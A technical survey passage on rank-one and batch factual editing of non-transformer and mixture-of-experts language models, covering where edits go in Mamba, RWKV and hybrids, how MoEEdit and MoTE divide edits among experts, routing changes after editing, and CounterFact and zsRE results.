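These edits show that a least-squares update can damage related facts in Mamba, as it does in a transformer. The appendix does not report the edits' efficacy, generalization or specificity. The experimenters also could not use MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the MMLU test, to measure the effect on Mamba's general knowledge, because Mamba-2.8b has not been trained to follow instructions.

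### Why tracing pointed to the gate

W_o gave better edits than W_g. Before the sweep, W_g had seemed the natural place to edit because the gate, like a transformer's MLP, had most of its effect at the last subject token.

Sen Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for why W_o does better than W_g. First, the block's output o has a stronger effect than the gate at the last subject token. Second, they suggest that W_o may benefit from the division of labour between early-to-middle and later layers. The first explanation describes the output rather than the matrix. The second could explain why some layers are better than others, but not why W_o does better than W_g in the same layer, since the division of labour is the same for both.

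A simpler explanation is that W_o's output goes directly into the residual stream, so the search can give the block's output any value. With W_g, the search can only rescale what s already contains. Changing the gate has no effect on a channel where s is zero. If s is positive, the gate can raise the channel's contribution without limit but can push it only slightly below zero, because SiLU never goes below −0.278. When the gate's input is strongly negative, SiLU is almost flat, so gradient descent barely changes that input. These obstacles depend on the layer and could account for the sudden drops in the middle of the model. Comparing s and the gate inputs at layers where the edit works well and layers where it works poorly would show whether they do.

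The gate also operates under different conditions in tracing and editing. In a tracing run, the experimenter restores the gate for the right subject while s still belongs to the wrong one. During an edit, s belongs to the right subject, and the gate can take values that it never takes in ordinary text. A weak effect in tracing therefore does not imply that edits to W_g must fail, and in many layers they succeeded.

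W_a is a clearer example. It acts only through s, which had a weak effect at the early site, but editing W_a gave high scores in a range of layers. Tracing correctly indicated which token to edit and roughly which layers were too late, but it was a poor guide to which matrix to edit.

As in transformers, successful edits are weak evidence of where the model stores a fact. Edits succeed in W_a, W_g and W_o, and in many layers of each, so if success showed where a fact was stored, the same fact would have to be in all of those places. W_o is the best choice for editing Mamba because it scores higher than the other two, but its position in the block is enough to explain the higher scores.

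### Mamba-2, RWKV and hybrid models

As of late 2026, there seem to be no published fact edits of Mamba-2, RWKV or hybrid models such as Jamba, although some may have been missed. These models' equations still show where a rank-one edit could go.

Mamba-2 adds a normalisation step to the block and combines the input projections into one, according to *When control meets large language models* (2026). The equations in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025), which match this design, place the normalisation after the multiplication by the gate. The key for the output matrix is then

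k = RMSNorm(s ⊙ g)

Mamba-2 applies the normalisation before W_o, so the output of W_o still goes straight into the residual stream, and the model avoids the problem that Suresh and Hariharan found in Gemma-2. The key may also be more stable than in the original Mamba. If a prefix doubled every entry of s, the key would stay the same in Mamba-2, whereas in the original Mamba both the key and the change made by the edit would double.

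Edits to the input side would also behave differently in Mamba-2, where the quantities that control writing to and reading from the memory come from their own rows of the joint projection. An edit could therefore change what enters the memory without changing these quantities, which an edit to W_a in the original Mamba cannot do. However, the added normalisation would make each channel's contribution depend on all the others, so a large change in a few channels would shrink the rest.

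RWKV has two kinds of block, and each offers a possible place to edit. Its time-mixing block brings in information from earlier tokens. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) gives a simplified version of the output,

o = W_o(σ(r) ⊙ wkv)

where wkv is a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens, and σ(r) is a gate between 0 and 1. This is Mamba's arrangement again, with a gated recurrent product as the key and nothing after W_o.

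The channel-mixing block is RWKV's version of an MLP. *The Evolution of RWKV* (2024) defines it as

σ(W_r x) ⊙ (W_v φ(W_k x))

where φ is usually the square of ReLU. W_v looks like a down-projection with the key φ(W_k x), but a gate multiplies its output before it reaches the residual stream. ROME's first assumption therefore does not hold. If the gate is 0.1 in some entry, W_v has to change by 10 to change the residual stream by 1. The search for v* can take this into account at the edited prompt. If the gate rises to 0.2 in another context, however, the same edit has twice the intended effect in that entry. Comparing edits to W_v and to the time-mixing W_o would show whether ROME works better on the matrix that most resembles an MLP or on the one that writes directly to the residual stream.

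Hybrids offer more choices of where to edit, because many contain ordinary MLPs alongside recurrent and attention layers. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that stopped the last token of the prompt from reading other tokens through nine attention heads of Zamba2-7B. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but accuracy on tests of knowledge stayed at 70%. Stored knowledge thus reached the answer without these nine heads, which hints that an edit would not need to target them. The experimenters chose the heads for their importance to MMLU, so other attention heads may still help to recall facts.

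Editing a recurrent layer in a hybrid could also make the model look up the wrong item in the prompt, which CounterFact does not measure. Zeng and colleagues found that recurrent layers in hybrids prepare the queries that attention uses to look up items in the prompt, and that in larger models several blocks share this work. The same W_o processes the subject's token and the tokens where the model prepares a query, so an edit to a fact could also disturb the queries. An evaluation of such an edit should therefore test retrieval from the prompt as well as neighbouring facts.

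## Dividing one edit among the experts of a mixture-of-experts layer

In a dense transformer, choosing a layer determines which matrix ROME edits, because each layer has only one down-projection. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces a layer's MLP with many smaller MLPs, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. It can therefore hold many more parameters than a dense model with the same computation per token. In each layer, Mixtral-8x7B runs 2 of 8 experts per token, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B runs 4 of 32, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128.

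An edit to a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has to change the combined output of several experts, so the method needs a rule for dividing the change among them. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have no such rule. For this reason, *EngramEdit* (2026) leaves AlphaEdit out of its comparison of ways to edit MoE models.

### One fact, several keys

A learned function called the router chooses the experts. It has a vector e_j for each expert j and scores the expert by the dot product of e_j with the layer's normalised input x:

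s_j = e_jᵀx

The K experts with the highest scores form the set S. A softmax over their scores gives each of them a weight,

g_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_{i∈S} exp(s_i)

and all other experts have weight zero. With K = 2, for example, scores of 2.1 and 1.0 give weights of about 0.75 and 0.25.

Each expert is a gated MLP with its own three matrices. From the same input x it computes its own key k_j, and its own down-projection W_j maps that key to an output. The layer then returns

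m = Σ_j g_j W_j k_j

Maksimov and colleagues describe this as a mixture of associative memories. One fact has K keys, one for each active expert. The keys have no common coordinates, since the fifth entries of two experts' keys come from unrelated channels.

The layer is still a linear memory if we stack the weighted keys into one long vector ψ = (g₁k₁, …, g_N k_N), where N is the number of experts. Then m = [W₁ … W_N] ψ, and ROME's formula applies unchanged to the stacked matrix. The search for v* also stays the same, because it only overwrites the layer's total output. But ψ can change more abruptly than a dense model's key, because a small change in x can push an expert out of the top K and set its whole block of ψ to zero.

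### A derivation for a single fact

The following derivation extends ROME's formula to this layer, with a separate key covariance C_j for each expert. It is not a published editing method, but it makes clear how an edit should be divided. Let

r = v* − Σ_j g_j W_j k_j

be the output that is missing. The changes Δ_j to the down-projections must supply it, so Σ_j g_j Δ_j k_j = r. Among all changes that do, we want the one that minimises the total disturbance to ordinary keys, Σ_j tr(Δ_j C_j Δ_jᵀ).

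A Lagrange multiplier Λ turns this into Δ_j C_j = g_j Λ k_jᵀ, and therefore Δ_j = g_j Λ (C_j⁻¹k_j)ᵀ. Putting that into the constraint gives Λ = r / Σ_i g_i² k_iᵀC_i⁻¹k_i, and the update is

Δ_j = g_j r (C_j⁻¹k_j)ᵀ / Σ_i g_i² k_iᵀC_i⁻¹k_i

The edit makes one rank-one change to each active expert. Inactive experts have g_j = 0, so they do not change. If a single expert has all the gating weight, the formula reduces to ROME's.

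Expert j supplies a share of the correction r proportional to g_j² k_jᵀC_j⁻¹k_j. The router weight g_j is squared because an expert with a larger weight gets a larger change, and the layer then multiplies that expert's output by the same weight. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and equal values of k_jᵀC_j⁻¹k_j, the squares are 0.5625 and 0.0625, so the experts supply 90% and 10% of r. Before weighting, the first expert's output changes by 1.2r and the second's by 0.4r.

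Using a separate C_j for each expert is an approximation. When two experts are active for the same ordinary token, their edits both change its output, and since all the changes point along r, they can add up or cancel. Computing the exact minimum would require the covariance of the whole stacked vector ψ.

A small first step of gradient descent divides an edit by the same rule, with every C_j replaced by the identity. The gradient for W_j is proportional to g_j k_jᵀ, so the step changes expert j's contribution to the layer's output in proportion to g_j² k_jᵀk_j.

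### Editing only the top expert

A simpler approach would put the whole edit into the expert with the highest weight. In the example, that expert's output would have to change by r/0.75, or 1.33r, which causes only 11% more disturbance than dividing the edit. But if eight experts had equal weights and equal values of kᵀC⁻¹k, editing only one would cause eight times as much disturbance as dividing the edit.

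The two approaches also behave differently when the router treats a paraphrase differently. The next table shows how much of the intended correction arrives if the keys stay the same and only the routing changes:

| Routing of the paraphrase | Top expert edited alone | Divided edit |
|---|---|---|
| Same experts, same weights | 100% | 100% |
| Same experts, weights swapped | 33% | 60% |
| First expert replaced, second now has weight 0.75 | 0% | 30% |
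| Second expert replaced, first keeps weight 0.75 | 100% | 90% |

Dividing the edit helps when the router gives the first expert less weight, but the edit still depends on routing because the formula minimises disturbance for only one routing. A method that inserts several rows at once could include prefixed or reworded versions of the prompt with the same target, which would put part of the edit into every expert that any version reaches.

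ROME averages over random prefixes, which raises the same issue because the router may choose different experts after different prefixes. Averaging each k_j only over the prefixes for which the router chooses expert j would not account for how often that expert is active. Averaging the stacked vector ψ does account for this, but the edit then involves more than K experts.

### MoEEdit: solving for one expert at a time

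Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, edit many facts together. For the set E of new facts and the set P of inputs whose outputs should stay the same, they start from the objective

Σ_{i∈E} ‖Σ_j g_ij (W_j + Δ_j) k_ij − v_i‖² + Σ_{i∈P} ‖Σ_j g_ij Δ_j k_ij‖² + λ Σ_j ‖Δ_j‖²

The first term measures the error on the new facts, and the second measures the disturbance to other inputs. MEMIT trades off the same two terms, but here a weighted sum over experts replaces its single key. The third term adds a penalty on the size of the weight change.

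They then remove the second term by restricting each change to Δ_j = Δ̂_j P_j, where P_j is a null-space projection like AlphaEdit's, computed separately for each expert. For a single fact, the solution is

Δ_j = g_j r (P_j k_j)ᵀ / (λ + Σ_i g_i² k_iᵀP_i k_i)

This is the formula derived above with P_j in place of C_j⁻¹ and λ added to the denominator. An exact solution of MoEEdit's objective therefore also divides the correction among the experts according to their squared router weights.

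For a batch of facts, solving for all experts jointly requires inverting a matrix whose width is the number of experts times the inner width of one expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that width is 128 × 768 = 98,304. The matrix would take 38.7 GB in 32-bit numbers, compared with 2.4 MB for a single expert's matrix, and inverting it would take about 16,000 times as much arithmetic as inverting the 128 experts' separate matrices. Gu, Wei and colleagues count one such inversion for each entry of the residual stream. One would be enough, because all entries share the same matrix in their derivation, but even one is impractical.

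Their remedy is block coordinate descent, which solves for one expert while holding the others fixed:

1. For every fact in the batch, record the router weights, the projected keys k̃_ij = P_j k_ij and the target v_i. Set every Δ̂_j to zero.
2. Pick an expert n at random from those that are active for at least one fact.
3. For each fact, compute the gap ρ_i that remains after adding up the original outputs of all experts and the edits made so far to experts other than n.
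4. Find the best change for expert n by regularised least squares: Δ̂_n = (Σ_i g_in ρ_i k̃_inᵀ)(Σ_i g_in² k̃_in k̃_inᵀ + λI)⁻¹.
5. Go on to the next expert. After visiting all active experts, start another pass.
6. After the last pass, add Δ̂_n P_n to each W_n.

*MoEEdit*'s formula for the gap leaves out expert n's own original output. This is probably an error in the write-up, because an update computed that way would make the expert supply its old output a second time.

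Each step of block coordinate descent inverts a matrix only as wide as one expert. In a test on synthetic data, its running time stayed nearly constant up to 128 experts, while the joint solution became infeasible beyond about 60. However, skipping inactive experts saves little in larger batches. If routing were random, 50 facts would activate about 123 of Qwen3's 128 experts.

The objective has a single minimum, and the procedure converges to it, but a few passes may not be enough to get the division right. Suppose the weights are again 0.75 and 0.25, both projected keys have squared length 100, λ is 1, and the solver visits the lighter expert first in every pass. After four passes, the lighter expert supplies 56% of the correction and the heavier one 43%, whereas the exact solution gives them 10% and 89%. Both results reach at least 98% of the correction, so the difference can't be seen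 from the remaining error. The solver is slow to reach the right division because the expert visited first makes most of the correction alone, and the penalty λ then shifts the load only slowly.

Gu, Wei and colleagues used four passes for Qwen3-30B-A3B and ten for GPT-OSS-20B. As they increased the number of passes, efficacy and generalization rose quickly and then levelled off, while specificity kept rising gradually. This would fit the explanation that early passes insert the facts and later ones improve how the edit is divided among the experts.

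### MoTE: a smaller inversion and experts tied together

Maksimov and colleagues avoid the large matrix in a different way. Let the columns of Ψ be the stacked keys ψ of the T facts in a batch, and the columns of R their missing outputs. The exact joint solution, leaving the projections aside, is RΨᵀ(ΨΨᵀ + λI)⁻¹, and the Woodbury identity turns it into

R (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ Ψᵀ

The matrix to invert now has one row and one column per fact. For a batch of 50 facts it is 50 by 50, no matter how many experts the layer has. The joint problem is therefore not inherently intractable, despite the size of the first matrix. The same identity connects EMMET with MEMIT in dense models.

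Each entry of ΨᵀΨ measures how much two facts overlap:

Σ_j g_fj g_hj k_fjᵀk_hj

Only experts active for both facts f and h contribute to this sum. Two facts that share no experts have zero overlap and cannot interfere with each other in the edited layer.

Maksimov and colleagues combined this solution with a shortcut for editing several layers and got unsatisfactory edits. They concluded that the solution ignores what the experts have in common. Their method, MoTE, therefore ties the experts together with a Tucker decomposition, which describes a three-dimensional array by a small core array and one matrix for each dimension. The change to expert j has the form

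Δ_j = U_out (Σ_a U_e[j, a] G_a) U_inᵀ P_j

All experts share the small matrices G_a, which make up the core. U_e[j, a] determines how much of each G_a goes into expert j. U_out and U_in map between the small matrices and the full width of the model.

MoTE computes the three U matrices once, from the original down-projections, and keeps them fixed. For each fact, it compresses the keys with U_in and sums them over the experts, weighted by g_j and U_e[j, a]. It then finds the core by regularised least squares, again inverting a matrix with no more rows than there are facts.

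Because the experts share the core, the edit also changes those that the router did not choose. This might help the edit carry over to paraphrases routed to other experts, but it also lets the edit do damage in more places. U_out covers only some directions of the residual stream, and MoTE can't supply any part of r outside them, so ROME's guarantee that the layer returns v* no longer holds, even for a single fact.

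The idea that experts share structure is also questionable for the inner channels. Reordering one expert's channels, by permuting the matching rows and columns of its three matrices, leaves the model's computation unchanged but changes U_in, because U_in treats channel 5 of every expert as the same channel. MoTE's edit therefore depends on an arbitrary ordering, unless all experts started training as copies of one MLP and their channels still correspond.

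MoTE saves most of its time through the shortcut for several layers. MEMIT recomputes keys and gaps at each layer, and so does MoEEdit. MoTE solves only for the last edited layer L and reuses the core in each lower layer ℓ, divided by L − ℓ + 1. Maksimov and colleagues also applied this shortcut to block coordinate descent and to the exact solution. The table gives the seconds needed for 1,000 CounterFact edits once all target values were known:

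| Solver | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoEEdit | 477 | 469 | 717 |
| Block coordinate descent with the shortcut | 105 | 124 | 208 |
| Exact solution with the shortcut | 82 | 101 | 121 |
| MoTE | 77 | 89 | 113 |

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the shortcut alone made block coordinate descent 4.6 times as fast, out of a total speed-up of 6.2 for MoTE.

The shortcut has a weak theoretical basis. When the exact solution uses the shortcut, it writes the last layer's keys into the experts of lower layers, although expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in another. MoTE translates the core with each layer's own U matrices, but the signs of these matrices' columns are arbitrary, and flipping one would change the edit in that layer. The last layer already receives the full correction, so edits can succeed whatever happens in the lower layers.

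This offers another explanation for the poor results of the exact solution. MoEEdit also treats the experts as independent blocks, yet its average score was higher than MoTE's in five of six comparisons. The shortcut may therefore have contributed more to the poor results than the missing ties between experts. Running the exact solution separately at each layer would test this.

### A covariance for each expert

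In a dense model, multiplying C by a constant leaves ROME's update unchanged. In an MoE layer, the relative sizes of the C_j affect how the edit is divided. To measure total disturbance, C_j should average k_jk_jᵀ over all tokens, counting zero for those that go elsewhere and weighting the rest by g_j². Averaging only over the tokens that reach expert j would make a rarely used expert seem as disruptive to edit as a busy one. If the lighter expert in the two-expert example sees a ninth as many tokens as the other but is otherwise comparable, its C_j is a ninth as large and its kᵀC⁻¹k is nine times as large, so the split changes from 90:10 to 50:50.

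Rarely used experts also have the fewest keys for estimating C_j. Gu, Wei and colleagues use 100,000 samples, as do Maksimov and colleagues. If a sample is one token, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B gets 6,250 keys on average, about eight times its inner width of 768. An expert in GPT-OSS-20B gets 12,500 on average, about four times its width of 2,880. For dense models, Gupta, Lu and colleagues recommended ten times the width. A Qwen3 expert with a tenth of the average traffic would get 625 keys, which is fewer than its width, so C_j would have no inverse.

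If the samples are whole texts, as they seem to be in ROME's code, there is no shortage of keys. At 440 tokens per text, an average expert in Qwen3 would get 2.75 million.

A shortage of samples would be harder to notice with a projection than with C⁻¹. Trying to invert a matrix that has no inverse usually causes an error or very large numbers, but the projection treats every direction absent from the sample as free to change. For an expert with no samples, it would allow changes in every direction.

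Using keys from other experts does not help, because their entries correspond to different channels. The method could instead keep sampling until every expert has enough keys, or add a small multiple of the identity matrix to each C_j.

### Shared experts

Some MoE models also have a shared expert, which processes every token alongside the routed experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared expert has 5,632 channels, four times the 1,408 of a routed expert, and the router selects 4 of the 60 routed experts for each token. In the derivation, the shared expert is one more term with its own weight, key and covariance. Its covariance is easy to estimate because it processes every token.

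Whether to edit the shared expert is less clear. A change to it applies to every paraphrase, whichever experts the router selects. But it also affects every other token, while a routed expert in Qwen1.5-MoE processes one token in 15 on average. Minimising disturbance therefore favours editing the routed experts more, although this makes the edit more dependent on routing. An experimenter could also edit only the routed experts.

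Even then, the missing output r must account for the shared expert's contribution. Otherwise the routed experts would produce all of v* and the layer would add the shared expert's output on top. Maksimov and colleagues edited Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, but their equations have no term for the shared expert. It is unclear whether they edited the shared expert.

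### How facts spread over experts

If a single expert stored each fact, one could edit that expert and ignore the rest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested how much recall depends on particular experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, Mixtral and OLMoE, which has 16 layers with 64 experts each. They scored each inner channel by how much its output, multiplied by the router weight, raised the log-probability of the right answer. For each of 12 relations, they found the 100 highest-scoring channels and ranked the routed experts by how many of these channels each contained. They then disabled the top 1, 5 or 10 experts in the whole model.

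The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer with 0, 1, 5 and 10 experts removed. This score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 0.71 / 0.68 / 0.68 / 0.40 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.76 / 0.76 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.93 |
| Country and language | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.92 / 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 1.0 / 0.97 |
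| Name and birthplace | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.80 / 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.87 / 0.85 / 0.83 / 0.87 |
| Fruit and its inside colour | 0.74 / 0.68 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.60 / 0.52 / 0.41 | 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.60 / 0.56 |

None of the 12 relations depended on a single expert. Removing the top expert lowered the score by at most 0.16 in OLMoE, 0.06 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.02 in Mixtral. Removing ten experts also lowered Mixtral's score the least on most relations, even though ten is 4% of its experts and about 1% of those in the other two models. Li and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of one MLP, which would make them more alike.

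The study's abstract reports a 76% drop for OLMoE, but the score on capitals fell *to* 0.76, a drop of 24%. Qwen1.5-MoE lost 44% on the same relation. Li and colleagues say Qwen is more robust because it is deeper and has a shared expert. OLMoE did lose more on most of the other relations, but the study compares three models that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the cause. Removing ten random experts for comparison would show how much of each loss comes from the choice of experts.

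Another experiment limited how many experts each layer could use. With the shared expert and only the highest-weighted routed expert, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 0.59, compared with 0.63 for the full model. With the shared expert and only the second-ranked one, it scored 0.01. Mixtral scored 0.67 with its top expert and 0.73 with both. In these two models, the highest-weighted expert in each layer thus contributes most of the performance, which fits the large share that the derivation gives it. OLMoE needed more than one expert per layer. The right answer was among its ten most probable in only 18% of cases with one expert, but in 81% with three.

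In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared expert held about 75% of the 100 highest-scoring channels and 62% of the top 300. An even spread would give 50%, because for any one token the shared expert has as many active channels as the four routed experts combined. Editing only the routed experts would leave the shared expert's channels unchanged, but the edit could still succeed by outweighing them, as in a dense model.

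*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) argues that MoE models can store facts in sparse, task-specific circuits, and presents its analysis as theoretical support for Li and colleagues' findings. The removal results show such specialisation only for groups of experts and whole relations, not for single facts.

Causal tracing of single experts also gives different answers for different models. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, put noise on the subject of CounterFact prompts and restored the MoE output at the last token of the prompt. They measured how far this reopened the gap in score between the right answer and a false one. After choosing a layer and an expert on 128 facts, they tested both on another 128:

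| | Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 44 of 48 | 19 of 32 |
| Gain from restoring the whole layer output | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Gain from restoring the selected expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Difference from other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect. Restoring that expert's output from a different fact did not help, so the effect depends on the particular fact. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one, but restoring the two experts that the router had chosen worked better than restoring other pairs. The number of active experts does not explain this difference, because Qwen3 has a distinctive single expert even though it uses eight per token and Mixtral uses two.

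Qwen3 probably does not store these facts in that expert. The router chose it for 116 of the 128 test prompts, while a random choice would include it in only 8, and restoring it never made the right answer the most probable one. Its effect was large for relations whose answers are places, such as work locations and headquarters, and close to zero for music genres and playing positions, so it may help to produce a certain kind of answer.

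Lu and colleagues kept the routing fixed and restored experts only at the last token of the prompt. Li and colleagues also scored channels by their effect on the final prediction, and found experts mostly in the last third of Qwen1.5-MoE. Both studies therefore describe the late site. MoEEdit and MoTE edit layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where a dense model would have its early site. Restoring single experts at the last subject token in those layers would show whether a fact has a main expert where the edit is made.

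## Routing changes and measured edit quality in mixture-of-experts models

Dividing an edit among the experts can give the edited layer the intended output. But the edit also changes the residual stream, which the routers in later layers take as input. An edit to layer 7 can therefore send a token to different experts in layer 8 and beyond. This can't happen in a dense model, where every token goes through the same matrices before and after an edit.

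### How an edit reaches later routers

Let x be the normalised input of a later MoE layer, and let the columns of E be that router's expert vectors, so that the scores are s = Eᵀx. An edit lower down changes x by δx and the scores by Eᵀδx. Gu, Wei and colleagues approximate the resulting change in the router weights as

δg ≈ J Eᵀδx, where J = diag(g) − ggᵀ

Here g is a softmax over all experts and J is its matrix of derivatives. For a single expert, this gives δg_j ≈ g_j(δs_j − Σ_i g_i δs_i). Expert j gains weight if its score rises by more than the average score change across all experts, weighted by g.

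Only the part of δx within the span of the expert vectors affects routing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this span has at most 128 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions, so a disturbance in a random direction would have about a sixteenth of its squared length there. Gu, Wei and colleagues warn that J can amplify this part, but multiplying by J shrinks any change in scores to at most half its length, so any amplification must come from the size of the expert vectors.

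The formula describes well how weights shift among experts that stay active, but it leaves out the step that keeps only the K highest scores, so it also misses cases where one expert replaces another. Suppose K is 2 and three experts score 2.0, 1.10 and 1.05. If an edit raises the third score by 0.1, the formula predicts that the third expert's weight rises by 1.7 percentage points. In the actual layer, the third expert displaces the second, and its weight jumps from 0 to 30%.

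### What the null-space projection guarantees

MoEEdit tries to prevent these changes by leaving the edited layer's output unchanged for ordinary text. Like AlphaEdit, it allows changes to expert j only in directions that the expert's ordinary keys hardly use, here those with eigenvalues below 0.02. Every edit to that expert has the form Δ_j = Δ̂_j P_j, where P_j projects onto those directions. If a preserved key k_j has no component in them, Δ_j k_j is zero, so the layer's output stays the same for that text and the later routers receive the same input as before.

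This guarantee would be exact only with a threshold of zero, and then there would usually be nothing left to edit. For an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sample holds at least eight keys for each dimension of the key, so it will normally span every dimension. The threshold of 0.02 therefore does more than absorb rounding errors, because it opens up directions that preserved keys use a little. If the second moment is an average, the disturbance to one expert's output satisfies

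average of ‖Δ_j k_j‖² ≤ 0.02 ‖Δ_j‖²

where ‖Δ_j‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ_j. The limit becomes looser as edits accumulate and Δ_j grows.

The guarantee does not cover the edited prompts, because their residual stream has to change for the edit to work. As with AlphaEdit, it may not cover neighbouring subjects either. Unlike AlphaEdit on dense models, MoEEdit has no term that protects the keys of earlier edits. The lack of this term may matter less in a model with many experts, since two random sets of 8 experts out of 128 share an average of 0.5 experts.

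### Routing similarity after 1,000 edits

Gu, Wei and colleagues measured routing similarity in Qwen3-30B-A3B after 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 50. They compared MoEEdit with four methods based on gradient descent:

- FT is ordinary fine-tuning of the down-projections in one layer.
- FT-L is the same with a cap on the weight change.
- AdaLoRA trains small low-rank additions to the weights.
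- UnKE first searches for a new hidden state at the last subject token and then trains a layer to produce it.

In this test MoEEdit edited layers 3 to 7 and the others edited only layer 7. Maksimov and colleagues later added MoTE. Each cell of the table gives the average similarity in per cent, first for the edited prompts and then for 1,000 untouched CounterFact prompts. If r of the 8 chosen experts change, the similarity is (8 − r)/(8 + r), which gives the approximate values in the last column.

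| Method | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–30 | Layers 31–40 | Experts replaced out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoEEdit | 86.6 / 87.0 | 88.2 / 88.6 | 89.9 / 90.2 | 0.4–0.6 |
| MoEEdit without projection | 73.6 / 73.6 | 72.9 / 73.1 | 73.8 / 73.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| MoTE | 59.8 / 67.4 | 69.1 / 69.8 | 73.9 / 66.5 | 1.2–2.0 |
| UnKE | 52.5 / 49.9 | 44.1 / 41.9 | 44.8 / 43.8 | 2.5–3.3 |
| FT-L | 47.0 / 48.8 | 51.2 / 50.2 | 53.7 / 53.5 | 2.4–2.9 |
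| FT | 23.6 / 24.7 | 26.6 / 27.5 | 30.0 / 31.0 | 4.2–4.9 |
| AdaLoRA | 16.6 / 16.4 | 24.1 / 23.8 | 27.0 / 26.6 | 4.6–5.7 |

With MoEEdit, the router replaces about one expert for every two tokens. Gu, Wei and colleagues report close to one non-overlapping expert per token, but each replacement counts twice because the figure includes both the expert that leaves and the one that takes its place. They suggest that most of these replacements involve experts with low weights. The average KL divergence between the router's weights before and after editing was 0.02, compared with 0.083 without the projection.

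The projection accounts for about 15 points of similarity. Even without it, MoEEdit scores about 20 points above the best baseline, so much of its advantage comes from other parts of the method. Similarity is nearly the same for edited and untouched prompts, although the guarantee covers only preserved text. The projection may work partly by making edits smaller or less disruptive in general.

Gu, Wei and colleagues also argue that one changed routing choice causes others in later layers. If this effect dominated, similarity should fall with depth. But for most methods it rises slightly from layer 11 to layer 40, and only UnKE shows a clear fall.

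### Is a change of experts harmful?

A successful edit may require some rerouting. If experts specialise, a model that now places the Space Needle in Paris might use different experts for the rest of the sentence. In Mixtral, Lu and colleagues found that adding noise to the subject's name changed the pair of experts chosen at the end of the prompt in 70 of 128 cases. A routing similarity of 100% is therefore a sensible goal for prompts unrelated to the edit, but not necessarily for prompts about the edited fact.

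In the comparisons between MoEEdit and MoTE, lower routing similarity did not reduce specificity much. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoTE replaced two to four times as many experts as MoEEdit, but its specificity on CounterFact was only 1.4 points below the original MoEEdit result. On GPT-OSS-20B, MoTE's routing similarity was 69% to 75%, versus MoEEdit's 76% to 81%, and its specificity was slightly higher.

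Low routing similarity could be only a symptom of a large disturbance that would also harm a dense model. Running the edited model with the experts that the unedited model had chosen could test this. If the scores for neighbouring subjects recovered, rerouting would be the cause of the damage. Neither study of routing similarity ran this test.

### Scores on CounterFact and zsRE

The next two tables give efficacy, generalization and specificity as percentages after 1,000 edits in batches of 50. Gu, Wei and colleagues tested the first two models. Maksimov and colleagues reran MoEEdit on both and added Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

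| CounterFact | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.3 / 15.1 / 84.5 | 11.8 / 14.7 / 84.5 | 15.1 / 16.4 / 85.9 |
| FT | 80.7 / 64.0 / 41.4 | 83.4 / 58.4 / 55.7 | 84.8 / 66.3 / 44.9 |
| FT-L | 82.4 / 22.8 / 71.5 | 73.8 / 43.1 / 59.8 | 85.9 / 26.8 / 73.6 |
| AdaLoRA | 51.9 / 49.8 / 48.1 | 62.4 / 55.0 / 43.7 | 56.4 / 52.9 / 50.8 |
| UnKE | 89.3 / 82.9 / 48.2 | 78.0 / 44.4 / 73.9 | 87.8 / 74.8 / 52.1 |
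| MoEEdit, original | 99.3 / 94.1 / 81.0 | 95.9 / 44.1 / 81.1 | not tested |
| MoEEdit, rerun | 97.9 / 86.5 / 83.5 | 96.9 / 38.8 / 80.9 | 93.4 / 78.6 / 78.0 |
| MoTE | 97.0 / 82.6 / 79.6 | 94.6 / 37.6 / 81.9 | 89.2 / 68.4 / 75.3 |

| zsRE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 41.3 / 40.5 / 40.9 | 33.2 / 32.1 / 28.0 | 44.3 / 43.6 / 42.9 |
| FT | 6.4 / 6.1 / 2.2 | 25.6 / 23.4 / 17.6 | 8.2 / 7.4 / 3.8 |
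| FT-L | 44.2 / 42.5 / 41.9 | 32.8 / 33.1 / 30.1 | 47.9 / 45.9 / 37.6 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.7 / 3.6 / 4.7 | 43.5 / 43.0 / 33.6 | 7.4 / 7.1 / 6.9 |
| UnKE | 31.4 / 29.8 / 25.3 | 46.6 / 44.0 / 31.4 | 35.8 / 33.7 / 28.9 |
| MoEEdit, original | 84.5 / 78.0 / 42.8 | 81.7 / 68.4 / 32.6 | not tested |
| MoEEdit, rerun | 75.3 / 67.3 / 43.2 | 68.4 / 59.2 / 33.2 | 61.4 / 54.9 / 40.9 |
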